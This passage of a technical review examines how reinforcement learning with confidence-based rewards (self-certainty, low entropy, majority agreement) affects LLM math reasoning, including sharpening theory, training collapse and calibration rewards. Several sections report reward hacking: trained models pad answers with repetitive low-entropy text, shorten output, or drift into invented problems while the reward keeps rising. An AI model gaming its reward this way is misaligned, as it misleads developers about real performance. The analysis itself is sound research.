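Wang and colleagues also examined whether ordinary training changes which positions are uncertain. They took responses from Qwen3-14B after DAPO training on all tokens and calculated the entropy at each position under both the trained model and the base model. Of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under one model, 86.67% were also in the top 20% under the other, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Training tended to raise entropy most where it was already high. Training with a verifiable reward evidently doesn't require a model to become certain everywhere. But the overlap doesn't show how many of these positions are meaningful decisions, because a choice between "So" and "Thus" can stay uncertain just as easily.

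Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities mostly at high-entropy positions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning at 2,048 positions in mathematical text. The rank correlation between a position's entropy and the size of the change was 0.95, and the 10% of positions with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change. Some of this is expected because training pushes hardest on tokens the model was unsure of. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise found that training substantially shifts only a small fraction of next-token distributions.

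Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether changes at these positions account for the gain in accuracy. They compared four pairs of models, each a Qwen base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, using each model's most probable token at every position. Two of the pairs share a base model. On MATH-500, the trained model preferred a different token at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The base model's entropy at those positions was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere, and the trained model's choice was usually the base model's second or third most probable token.

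They then had the base model generate text, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. That result is guaranteed if both models always take their most probable token, because correcting every disagreement then produces the trained model's text word for word.

In a second, more informative version of the test, Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats. Replacing these tokens, between 1.2% and 8.3% of the total, matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs, came close for another, and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. For these models, much of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore comes from choosing better among the base model's own top candidates at uncertain positions.

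In a control experiment, replacing the base model's token with a random one from its top twenty did no better than leaving the text alone. But a random token often doesn't fit the sentence, so this shows only that arbitrary changes don't help. Using the trained model's tokens only where the two models disagree and entropy is low would show how much of the gain comes from positions that an entropy cutoff leaves out.

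## What happens when a model is rewarded for low entropy everywhere?

A reward for low average token entropy, high average log-probability or high self-certainty applies to every token in a trace, including the few uncertain ones where a different choice can change the answer. Such rewards are worth trying because test scores rise quickly at first and the training needs no answer key.

### Early gains without an answer key

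Zhao and colleagues introduced the self-certainty reward and used it to train two small Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. For comparison, they trained both models with a verifiable reward, and the larger one with a reward for reaching the group's most common answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with programming sets in the last two columns.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
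|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | untrained | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | answer key | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| 3B | untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 3B | answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B | most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| 3B | self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

When trained with self-certainty as the reward, the 3B model gained 11.9 points on GSM8K and 6.8 on MATH-500, compared with 15.3 and 9.2 when trained with the answer key. The self-certainty version gained more on both programming sets, although it had trained only on mathematics. The 1.5B model's jump on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because the model tended to produce repetitive text before this training.

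Entropy rewards also raise accuracy at first. Zhang and colleagues tested two rewards that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2025, one for low token entropy and one for high log-probability, both averaged over the length of the trace. After 20 updates, the token-entropy reward had raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.7% to 72.0%, the log-probability reward to 68.3%, and self-certainty to 62.1%.

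The gains extend beyond a few benchmarks, at least for Qwen models. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over twelve sets of mathematics and science questions. Self-certainty training raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 39.2% to 43.5%, almost as high as the 43.8% it reached when trained with an answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose only from 24.7% to 24.9%. For each model, the researchers used the saved version that did best on validation problems, so they still needed an answer key to decide when to stop training.

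### Why all three rewards lower entropy

Rewarding low token entropy directly lowers the model's entropy, because the average reward is the negative of that entropy. A log-probability reward favors traces to which the model already assigns high probability, and training makes them even more likely.

Self-certainty takes one more step. Zhang and colleagues start from an approximation for how a small update changes the entropy at one position:

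change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p(v), change in the logit of v)

The covariance is over tokens v drawn from the model's distribution. Raising self-certainty changes each logit in proportion to p(v) − 1/V, so the more likely a token is, the more its logit rises. Both quantities in the covariance therefore increase with p(v), so the covariance is positive and entropy falls unless all tokens are equally likely.

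In the committee problem, where the model gave "count" a probability of 0.6 and "choose" 0.4, both logits would rise, but that of "count" would rise 50% faster. The more probable word's lead grows for the same reason whether that word begins the sound method or the flawed one.

The proofs assume that training can adjust the distribution at each position separately, but a real model uses the same parameters at every position. The proof for self-certainty also assumes that training changes the logits directly, whereas GRPO reinforces whole traces that score above their group's average. In practice, entropy did fall steadily under all three rewards.

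### Sharpening

Lower entropy need not mean better answers. He and colleagues prove where repeated training leads in the simplest case, a reward of 1 for traces that reach the group's most common answer and 0 for all others. They consider an ideal update, which maximizes

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ current model)

The second term penalizes moving away from the current model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the probability of each trace by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If p is the total probability of traces that reach the majority answer, then after the update

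new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right answer at 30%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 30%.

| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

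The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so if the answer that started at 40% had been correct, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy to 93%.

By the theorem, p converges to 1, and the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a constant factor at each update. In the limit, the model produces only traces that reach the original majority answer, in their original proportions. A sound derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer therefore keep their relative frequencies.

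This result assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update raises its probability by a meaningful amount. A real update makes only part of the change that the ideal update would. If it made a tenth of the change, the first update in the example would raise the wrong answer's probability from 40% to about 42%.

The outcome also depends on each ideal update starting from the current model. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, training would stop at 64% in the example. Measuring from the original model offers little protection when the penalty is small, however. Zhao and colleagues did this with β = 0.005, which, for a reward of 0 or 1, would let virtually all the probability move to the majority answer.

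To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 traces per update. Over 50 updates, the share of traces giving the majority answer rose from 6.6–15.1% to 98.5–99.8%, and the majority answer did not change on any of the four problems.

The proof for log-probability and similar rewards is only a sketch. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because a less probable trace can have higher self-certainty.

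He and colleagues report that a model rewarded for agreement can become more accurate in a single attempt than its majority vote was before training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and its single attempts were then right 68.1% of the time, whereas a vote among 1,024 traces from the model before this training scored 50.8%. The theorem rules out such a gain because it assumes that training leaves each problem's majority answer unchanged, so that a fully sharpened model gives in one attempt the answer the original vote would have chosen. In this experiment, the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems, presumably because training on one problem affects the others.

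### Rise and collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO-17k. Early in training, rewarding the model's majority answer worked at least as well as using an answer key on three sets of contest problems. Later, the model's answers to the same problem kept agreeing more often, while its accuracy fell.

Across five confidence rewards, models eventually got worse under nearly every tested combination of sampling temperature, batch size, penalty for leaving the original model and number of traces per problem. With the majority reward, the smallest batches led to collapse within 20 updates. Sampling 32 traces per problem led to collapse within 180 updates, and sampling 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after roughly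 1,000 updates.

The self-certainty and majority rewards were the slowest to fail, and with tuned settings neither collapsed within one pass (about 265 updates). Self-certainty produced little improvement in these runs. The claim that collapse is inevitable with self-certainty therefore rests mostly on experiments by others.

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) copied the training settings of Zhao and colleagues but ran 300 updates, about six passes through MATH. Accuracy rose sharply in the first pass under all three rewards and later fell. The token entropy reward failed first, then log-probability, then self-certainty. By the end, training on self-certainty had lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 68.6% to 1.1% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 12.4% on MATH-500, while training with an answer key had raised it to 84.6% and 67.2%. Self-certainty failed much sooner than in He and colleagues'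 experiments, possibly because the learning rate was three times as high.

When Lu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for self-certainty, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. The fall was smaller in another comparison in the same study, where accuracy under self-certainty training peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

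The failures take different forms because the rewards can be exploited in different ways. One of the five rewards multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which favors short text, and models trained on it gave very brief answers. When a reward averages over tokens, a model can raise it by adding predictable text. If a 500-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3 nats and the model adds 1,500 repetitive tokens at 0.01 nats each, the average falls to 0.08 without any change to the solution.

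Ghimire and colleagues show traces of this kind. In one, a model trained on log-probability wrote the same line of algebra over and over. In another, a model trained on self-certainty correctly found a remainder of 23 but never put the answer in the required box. It went on to invent and work through an unrelated problem about eigenvectors, then another about matrices. The grading program would count this trace as wrong, although the reasoning about the original problem was right.

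This suggests that some of the collapse is a failure to stop and report the answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. The programming scores support this. After 300 updates of self-certainty training, the 3B model had nearly stopped solving grade-school mathematics problems, but it still solved 12.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 13.5% before training.

Sharpening alone cannot explain a fall in accuracy to zero. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 20% of the problems at the start. If training only made those answers more common, accuracy would settle at 20%. For accuracy to reach zero, the right answer must stop being the most common one on those problems, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The theorem explains how confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, but the collapse requires something else, such as the padding described above.

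During training, the reward is a poor indicator of trouble. For all three rewards, Ghimire and colleagues found almost no correlation between a batch's average reward and its true accuracy as training went on. They also found that the untrained 3B model's self-certainty barely differed between right and wrong MATH-500 responses. After training, it was higher for both. Although these comparisons mix different problems, they show that a developer without an answer key could see the reward rise throughout a collapse.

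### Training on one problem at a time

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems. They used average log-probability as the reward and trained for 100 passes, with eight traces per update. After each pass, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took its most probable token.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In two runs a wrong answer became right, and in one a right answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring trace was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, that trace was usually correct even though the model's most probable answer was wrong at the start.

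Training on a problem the model gets wrong can still help with others. In a further test, the researchers trained on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring traces were mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right, but they were the same two that had turned right when the model trained on them directly. The model was evidently already close to answering them correctly, so almost any sharpening might have been enough. They are therefore weak evidence of the effect on a typical unseen problem.

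### What the timing of collapse may measure

If confidence rewards help only while a model's preferences are mostly right, a model with better preferences should train longer before collapsing. He et al. measure this by training a model on the majority reward and tracking reward accuracy, the share of traces that get the same reward an answer key would give. The model collapse step is the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, nearly every trace gives the majority answer, and that answer is nearly always wrong.

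They compared this step with how much each of seven base models gained on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key. The last column shows a common alternative predictor, how much more often at least one of 256 attempts is right than a single attempt.

| Base model | Collapse step | Gain with an answer key | Gain from 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
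| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Ranking the models by the step at which they collapse gives the same order as ranking them by their gains, apart from one tie. The proposed explanation is that when a model's confidence tracks correctness well, most rewards go to right answers, and the updates keep reinforcing sound reasoning on other problems; when it tracks correctness poorly, errors dominate the updates from the start.

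But the study never measures that fit directly, for example by checking how often the most confident of several attempts at a problem is right. The collapse step could instead reflect how fast a model learns or how easily it falls into repetition. Five of the seven models are from the Qwen family, and all five lasted longer than the other two. The alternative predictor also ranks the models fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, and seven models are too few to show that the collapse step is better.

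The ranking may also depend on the training settings. In the table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapses before the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, but with the tuned settings reported in an appendix, the math model is more stable.

The measure uses less than a fifth of the tokens of full training runs. He and colleagues also present it as needing no answer key, but computing it as defined requires one, because reward accuracy compares rewards based on the majority answer with the true rewards.

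### Better formatting first, then fewer right answers

To look more closely at why scores rise and then fall, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models on MATH with each of the three rewards for up to 80 updates. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. For Qwen2.5-3B with the self-certainty reward, the MATH-500 score rose from 52.4% to 58.3% at update 20, then fell to 52.6%, 49.6% and 45.4% at updates 40, 60 and 80.

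They also counted right answers whether or not the model had put them in the required box:

| Update | Right, boxed | Right, not boxed | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 updates of this run, the score rose by 28 problems, even though the number of right answers fell by two. Only boxed answers earn credit, and the whole gain came from the model boxing more of its right answers.

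The paper gives the last total as 235 right and 261 wrong, and describes a fall from 291 right to 235. But its counts for the separate categories add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the paper appears to have swapped the two totals. The correct fall is 30 problems, from 291 to 261, not 56. This is still a real decline, and later scores continue to fall.

The gains of the Qwen3 models seem to have a similar cause. On MATH-500, the researchers allowed at most 3,072 tokens per response. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B finds the remainder of a polynomial division, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then goes back and forth over how to write the answer until it runs out of tokens. After 40 updates of token-entropy training, it reaches the same answer in a short solution and boxes it. After 80 updates, its solution is short but wrong because it adds up the terms in x as −5x instead of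 −13x and doesn't check the result.

The token-entropy reward raised Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 updates but lowered its score on AIME 2025, where responses could be more than six times as long, from 50.0% to 30.8%. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the model probably went from solving 13 problems to solving eight. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but the drop is consistent with the reward mainly teaching the model to finish sooner, which would help less when responses can be longer.

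### Does losing transitional words cause the decline?

Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to the loss of fourteen transitional words, such as "but", "wait", "maybe" and "suppose", which are often forking tokens. In their account, an untrained model uses these words too often and fails to finish. Lowering entropy first removes the excess, then also removes words that express useful doubt.

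The words did become rarer during self-certainty training. The table gives their frequency in MATH-500 responses, per thousand.

| Model | Update 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54 | 44 | 41 | 38 | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The timing doesn't fit the explanation very well. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the drop in these words' frequency came in the first 20 updates, while its score was rising. For Qwen3-4B, the frequency was the same at updates 20 and 80, but its MATH-500 score fell from 57.1% to 52.2% between them. However, timing alone can't easily rule out that losing these words first helps and then hurts.

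Ghimire and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen2.5-3B. During self-certainty training, the frequency of transitional words rose from 0.092 to 0.126 in the first ten updates, then fell to 0.076 by update 58. Their starting value is 13 times the one Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model, so the two teams must have counted differently.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and rewarded the average self-certainty of only part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast early gains and then a large decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain, with accuracy ending at about 60%. This suggests that pressure on uncertain tokens didn't cause the decline, since the second reward acts on them most directly but did less harm. The evidence is limited to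 one reported curve per variant, and low self-certainty doesn't always mean high entropy.

One of their examples also shows that a model can keep checking its work and still get worse. After long self-certainty training, a model repeatedly listed and verified the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had already computed 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty on this response was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the best earlier version.

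He et al. object on other grounds. In both the Qwen and Llama families, base models started with higher entropy than versions that had learned from worked examples, but collapsed sooner. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine whether sharpening helps. The comparison shows that high entropy doesn't guarantee good reasoning, but it is between different models. Removing useful uncertainty from a single model could still do harm, as the temperature experiments on forking tokens suggest.

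The loss of transitional words is a well-documented side effect of these rewards, but it has not been shown to cause the decline in accuracy. Longer padding, unboxed answers and stronger preferences for wrong answers appear in the same training runs, and each could lower the score. To isolate the effect of the words, one could block them in a model without this training and see whether its accuracy falls by a similar amount.

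### Models that kept improving

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in mathematics, didn't decline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With the self-certainty reward, its MATH-500 score rose at every measurement, from 53.2% to 67.0% after 80 updates. Its GSM8K score rose from 26.5% to 77.9%, with nearly all of the gain in the first 20 updates. That early gain again looks more like learning to present answers than learning mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model with strong knowledge of a subject can reason well with fewer transitional words, but they didn't count those words for this model.

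Zhang and colleagues may have stopped training before the improvement could reverse. Lu and colleagues trained the same model with the same reward and found that its accuracy on the training problems eventually declined, as it did for their other two models. He and colleagues put the model's collapse under the majority reward at update 160, twice as far as Zhang and colleagues trained.

A second exception is a 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He and colleagues trained it with the majority reward, and its reward accuracy stayed above 80% through a full pass of training, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed. This fits the idea that a model can train longer before collapsing when its preferred answers are usually right. The researchers also found that very small training sets can prevent collapse.

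Instruction-tuned models can get worse from the start of training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH-500 over 80 updates of self-certainty training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's low initial entropy. To test this, they blended its parameters with those of the base model in various proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved with training, and those at 0.436 or less hardly did. But the experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of formatting, because blending in more of the instruction-tuned model presumably also improves formatting, which leaves less for the reward to fix.

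The evidence on harder problems is more favorable to confidence rewards than the collapse on MATH would suggest. Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the difficult DAPO-17k problems and tested it on three sets:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva (university-level problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| Answer key | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| Self-certainty | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |

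Self-certainty training tripled the score on Minerva, slightly exceeding the result with an answer key, and nearly matched the answer-key result on MATH-500. But it lowered the score by more than ten points on GSM8K, the easiest of the three sets. According to the paper's main results, all runs lasted six passes through the data, but its list of settings gives only 73 updates for the 7B model, compared with 300 for the 3B model that collapsed. If the list is right, the 7B results probably capture the early rise and can't show whether a larger model on harder problems would have avoided the fall.

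## Can training reward confidence only where it helps?

Researchers have tried to prevent the eventual decline under confidence rewards by restricting what the reward applies to or by adding a check on the reasoning. Many of these remedies require an answer key, and the main attraction of confidence rewards is that they don't need one. A remedy can also raise accuracy without making confidence a better guide to correctness, so the table separately lists the evidence on how well confidence tracks correctness.

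| What training rewards | Answer key needed? | Evidence of a better link between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, with more freedom at uncertain tokens | Yes | None |
| Self-certainty of the least certain tokens | No | None |
| Right answers reached with low or falling entropy (Wei and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues) | Yes | None |
| Gradual progress towards the right answer (Gai and colleagues) | Yes | Indirect: fewer flaws in the reasoning |
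| Right answers with calibrated stated confidence (*Beyond Binary Rewards*) | Yes | Better calibration and AUROC |
| Agreement, on a small set of problems (He and colleagues) | No | None |
| The model's own check of its answer (He and colleagues) | No | None |
| Self-certainty plus another model's judgment (Ghimire and colleagues) | No, but it needs a trained judge | Better separation than with self-certainty alone |

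### Protecting uncertain tokens

An entropy bonus, a small reward for high entropy at every position, is a common way to keep a model from becoming too certain. It is a confidence reward with the sign reversed and has a similar weakness. Most positions in a trace have only one sensible next token, and the bonus makes the model less certain there too.

Even a small change at these positions can do damage. Suppose a trace has 800 of them, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong digit or word ending. The model makes no errors at these positions 45% of the time. If the bonus doubles the chance of an error to 0.2%, that falls to 20%. The evidence for this concern is indirect. It comes from the temperature experiments, in which extra randomness at low-entropy positions could produce nonsense, but those experiments changed how the model sampled its text, not how it was trained.

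Loosening the clipping limit is more selective, because it doesn't change how far tokens with a high probability can rise. GRPO and DAPO divide each token's new probability by its old one, and a token in a rewarded trace stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes an upper limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token that starts at 0.3 can rise to 0.36 before it is clipped, and with DAPO's limit of 1.28 it can rise to 0.384. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach either limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

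Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 therefore does not affect tokens with a probability above 0.83. It mainly affects forking tokens, where no single choice dominates. An unlikely token sampled where the model is confident can also reach the limit, but this is rare.

Other methods adjust the training signal. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Tan and Pan that scales each token's signal by that token's entropy. They also describe other 2025 methods that use entropy terms to encourage exploration. Like looser clipping, these methods build on training with a verifiable reward.

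PEAR, a 2025 method by Huang, Lu and Zhang, penalizes high average entropy in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Two teams tested it on Qwen3-8B with conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 77.2%, while Wei and colleagues found a slight rise, from 74.0% to 74.6%. Jiang's team trained on grade-school problems and Wei's on much harder ones. Penalizing uncertainty on easy problems may teach a model to stop exploring, which would hurt it on hard ones.

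Only Lu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, rewarded confidence on selected tokens without using an answer key in training. The reward favored higher confidence in the least certain tenth of tokens, whereas looser clipping allows the model to stay uncertain at such tokens. No experiment covered here directly compares the two approaches.

### Rewarding a particular course of confidence

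Three teams built rewards on the patterns they had found in how confidence changes through a trace. Wei and colleagues divide a trace into chunks of 50 tokens and average the token entropy in each. For every chunk, they take the highest entropy from that point to the end of the trace, and they call the resulting curve an envelope. If M is the envelope's average, a right answer earns

(1 − M / log 20) · exp(−0.05 · (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length)

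and a wrong answer earns nothing. The mean and standard deviation are those of the group of attempts at the same problem, so shorter attempts earn slightly more. The example below leaves out the length factor.

| Entropy in four successive chunks | Average entropy | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
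| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

The score penalizes entropy that rises late, but it doesn't require entropy to fall. A flat trace gets the same score as a falling one with the same average, and a trace that is confident from the start gets the highest score. In practice, the score works much like an ordinary low-entropy reward given only for correct answers.

Jiang and colleagues reward drops in entropy from one token to the next. They add up the drops, ignoring any below 0.01 nats, and divide the total by the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens plus one. A right answer receives a reward of 1 plus 0.3 times this score, up to a maximum of 1.5. A readable wrong answer receives 0.1. A second phase of training replaces the entropy bonus with a bonus for right answers that are shorter than the group's average.

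With the published settings, nearly every right answer would earn the maximum of 1.5, so the bonus could not favor one over another. In a trace of 1,600 tokens, drops totalling about 12 nats are enough to reach the maximum, and the paper reports a total of about 281 nats per trace on GSM8K. The accuracy results suggest that the training code may differ from the description, though. Dividing by the square root of the length should also leave most right answers at the maximum, but it gave an average accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 68.4% for the logarithm.

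Gai and colleagues use forced answers instead of token entropy. At each of six points from the start to the end of a trace, they have the model answer immediately, ten times, and record the share of correct answers. They then subtract a weighted sum of the six shares from the trace's usual training signal, using the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 in order.

If the shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the total is −0.80, so the trace's signal rises by 0.80. If every forced answer is right from the start, the weights cancel and the signal doesn't change. The method therefore gives no bonus for early confidence in the right answer, but doesn't penalize it outright. It penalizes a trace that starts near the right answer and then moves away from it.

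The paper's abstract describes the method as needing no external labels, but the method scores the forced answers against an answer key. It rewards a rise in the probability of the right answer, which is much closer to the true-answer gain in the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption than to the model's own confidence.

The table gives the percentage of right answers with each method.

| Source | Model | Questions | Untrained | Ordinary verifiable reward | New reward |
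|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | four sets | 36.5 | not tested | 50.8 |
| Wei and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | four sets | 58.1 | not tested | 72.2 |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | four sets | 74.0 | not tested | 78.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | five sets | 63.0 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | five sets | 79.2 | 79.4 | 82.5 |
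| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | five sets | 82.3 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | five sets | 82.0 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Gai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | easier arithmetic puzzles | – | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Gai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | harder arithmetic puzzles | – | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Gai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | science questions | – | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| Gai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard mathematics | – | 32.2 | 35.1 |

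The comparison with an ordinary verifiable reward matters because Qwen models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with six others that shorten reasoning, but not with training on right answers alone. Much of their gain seems to come from finishing within the token limit. Their 1.5B model initially failed 381 test problems, and after training it solved 27.6% of them. In almost all of these cases, the untrained model had used up its 16,384 tokens without settling on an answer, while the trained model needed 2,700 on average. The starting scores also look low. Wei and colleagues measured 69.6% on MATH-500 before training and 80.2%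 after, but Jiang and colleagues measured 82.1% for the same untrained model with the same token limit. The clearest result is therefore that average trace length fell by 32% to 53% across the three models.

Jiang and colleagues did compare their method with the ordinary reward, but their 68.4% is the best of four training runs, which averaged 66.1%. For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the 2.4-point advantage over the ordinary reward comes from solving two more AIME problems and two more AMC problems. Neither team tested whether confidence was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after training.

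The evidence from Gai and colleagues is stronger, especially on the harder puzzles, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Their new reward raised accuracy on these puzzles by 42 points. Part of that gain comes from extra use of the answer key, since even a trace with a wrong final answer earns credit if some of its forced answers are right. When they applied the reward only to traces with right final answers, accuracy still rose by 24 points.

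The easier puzzles are more informative about the reasoning because accuracy on them hardly changed. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 11.2% to 3.1%, and the right answer tended to gain probability more gradually through the trace. This suggests that the final answer came to depend more on the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that a confident trace became more likely to be right than an unconfident one.

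### Rewarding calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains that link directly. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. It makes a confident error much more costly than a hesitant one:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
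|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

An ordinary verifiable reward would give 1 for either right answer and 0 for either wrong one.

The model cannot increase its expected reward by choosing a worse answer and reporting low confidence in it. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

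Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The proof therefore requires a bounded score, and the logarithmic score has no lower limit.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. As another comparison, they trained a second model to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

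| Training | HotpotQA: % right | AUROC | Calibration error | Mathematics: % right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary verifiable reward | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary reward plus second model | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

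This is the clearest case of a reward that improves the link between confidence and correctness, because accuracy stayed almost the same while AUROC and calibration improved. The reward matters more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the ordinarily trained model received the same instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On six question sets outside its training, the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 0.21, which is still large but lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training and the 0.40 before any training.

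The AUROC values pool different questions, and a high value is easier to reach than usual on HotpotQA because the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. A model could therefore improve its score just by noticing that information was missing. However, weighting votes by stated confidence beat ordinary majority voting on average over seven datasets, which suggests that confidence also carries some information about which attempts at the same question are correct.

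The calibration reward applies to the confidence the model states, so it doesn't necessarily change the probabilities of the answer tokens. Later work, such as *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, extends the idea to the reasoning itself.

### Training on a small set of problems

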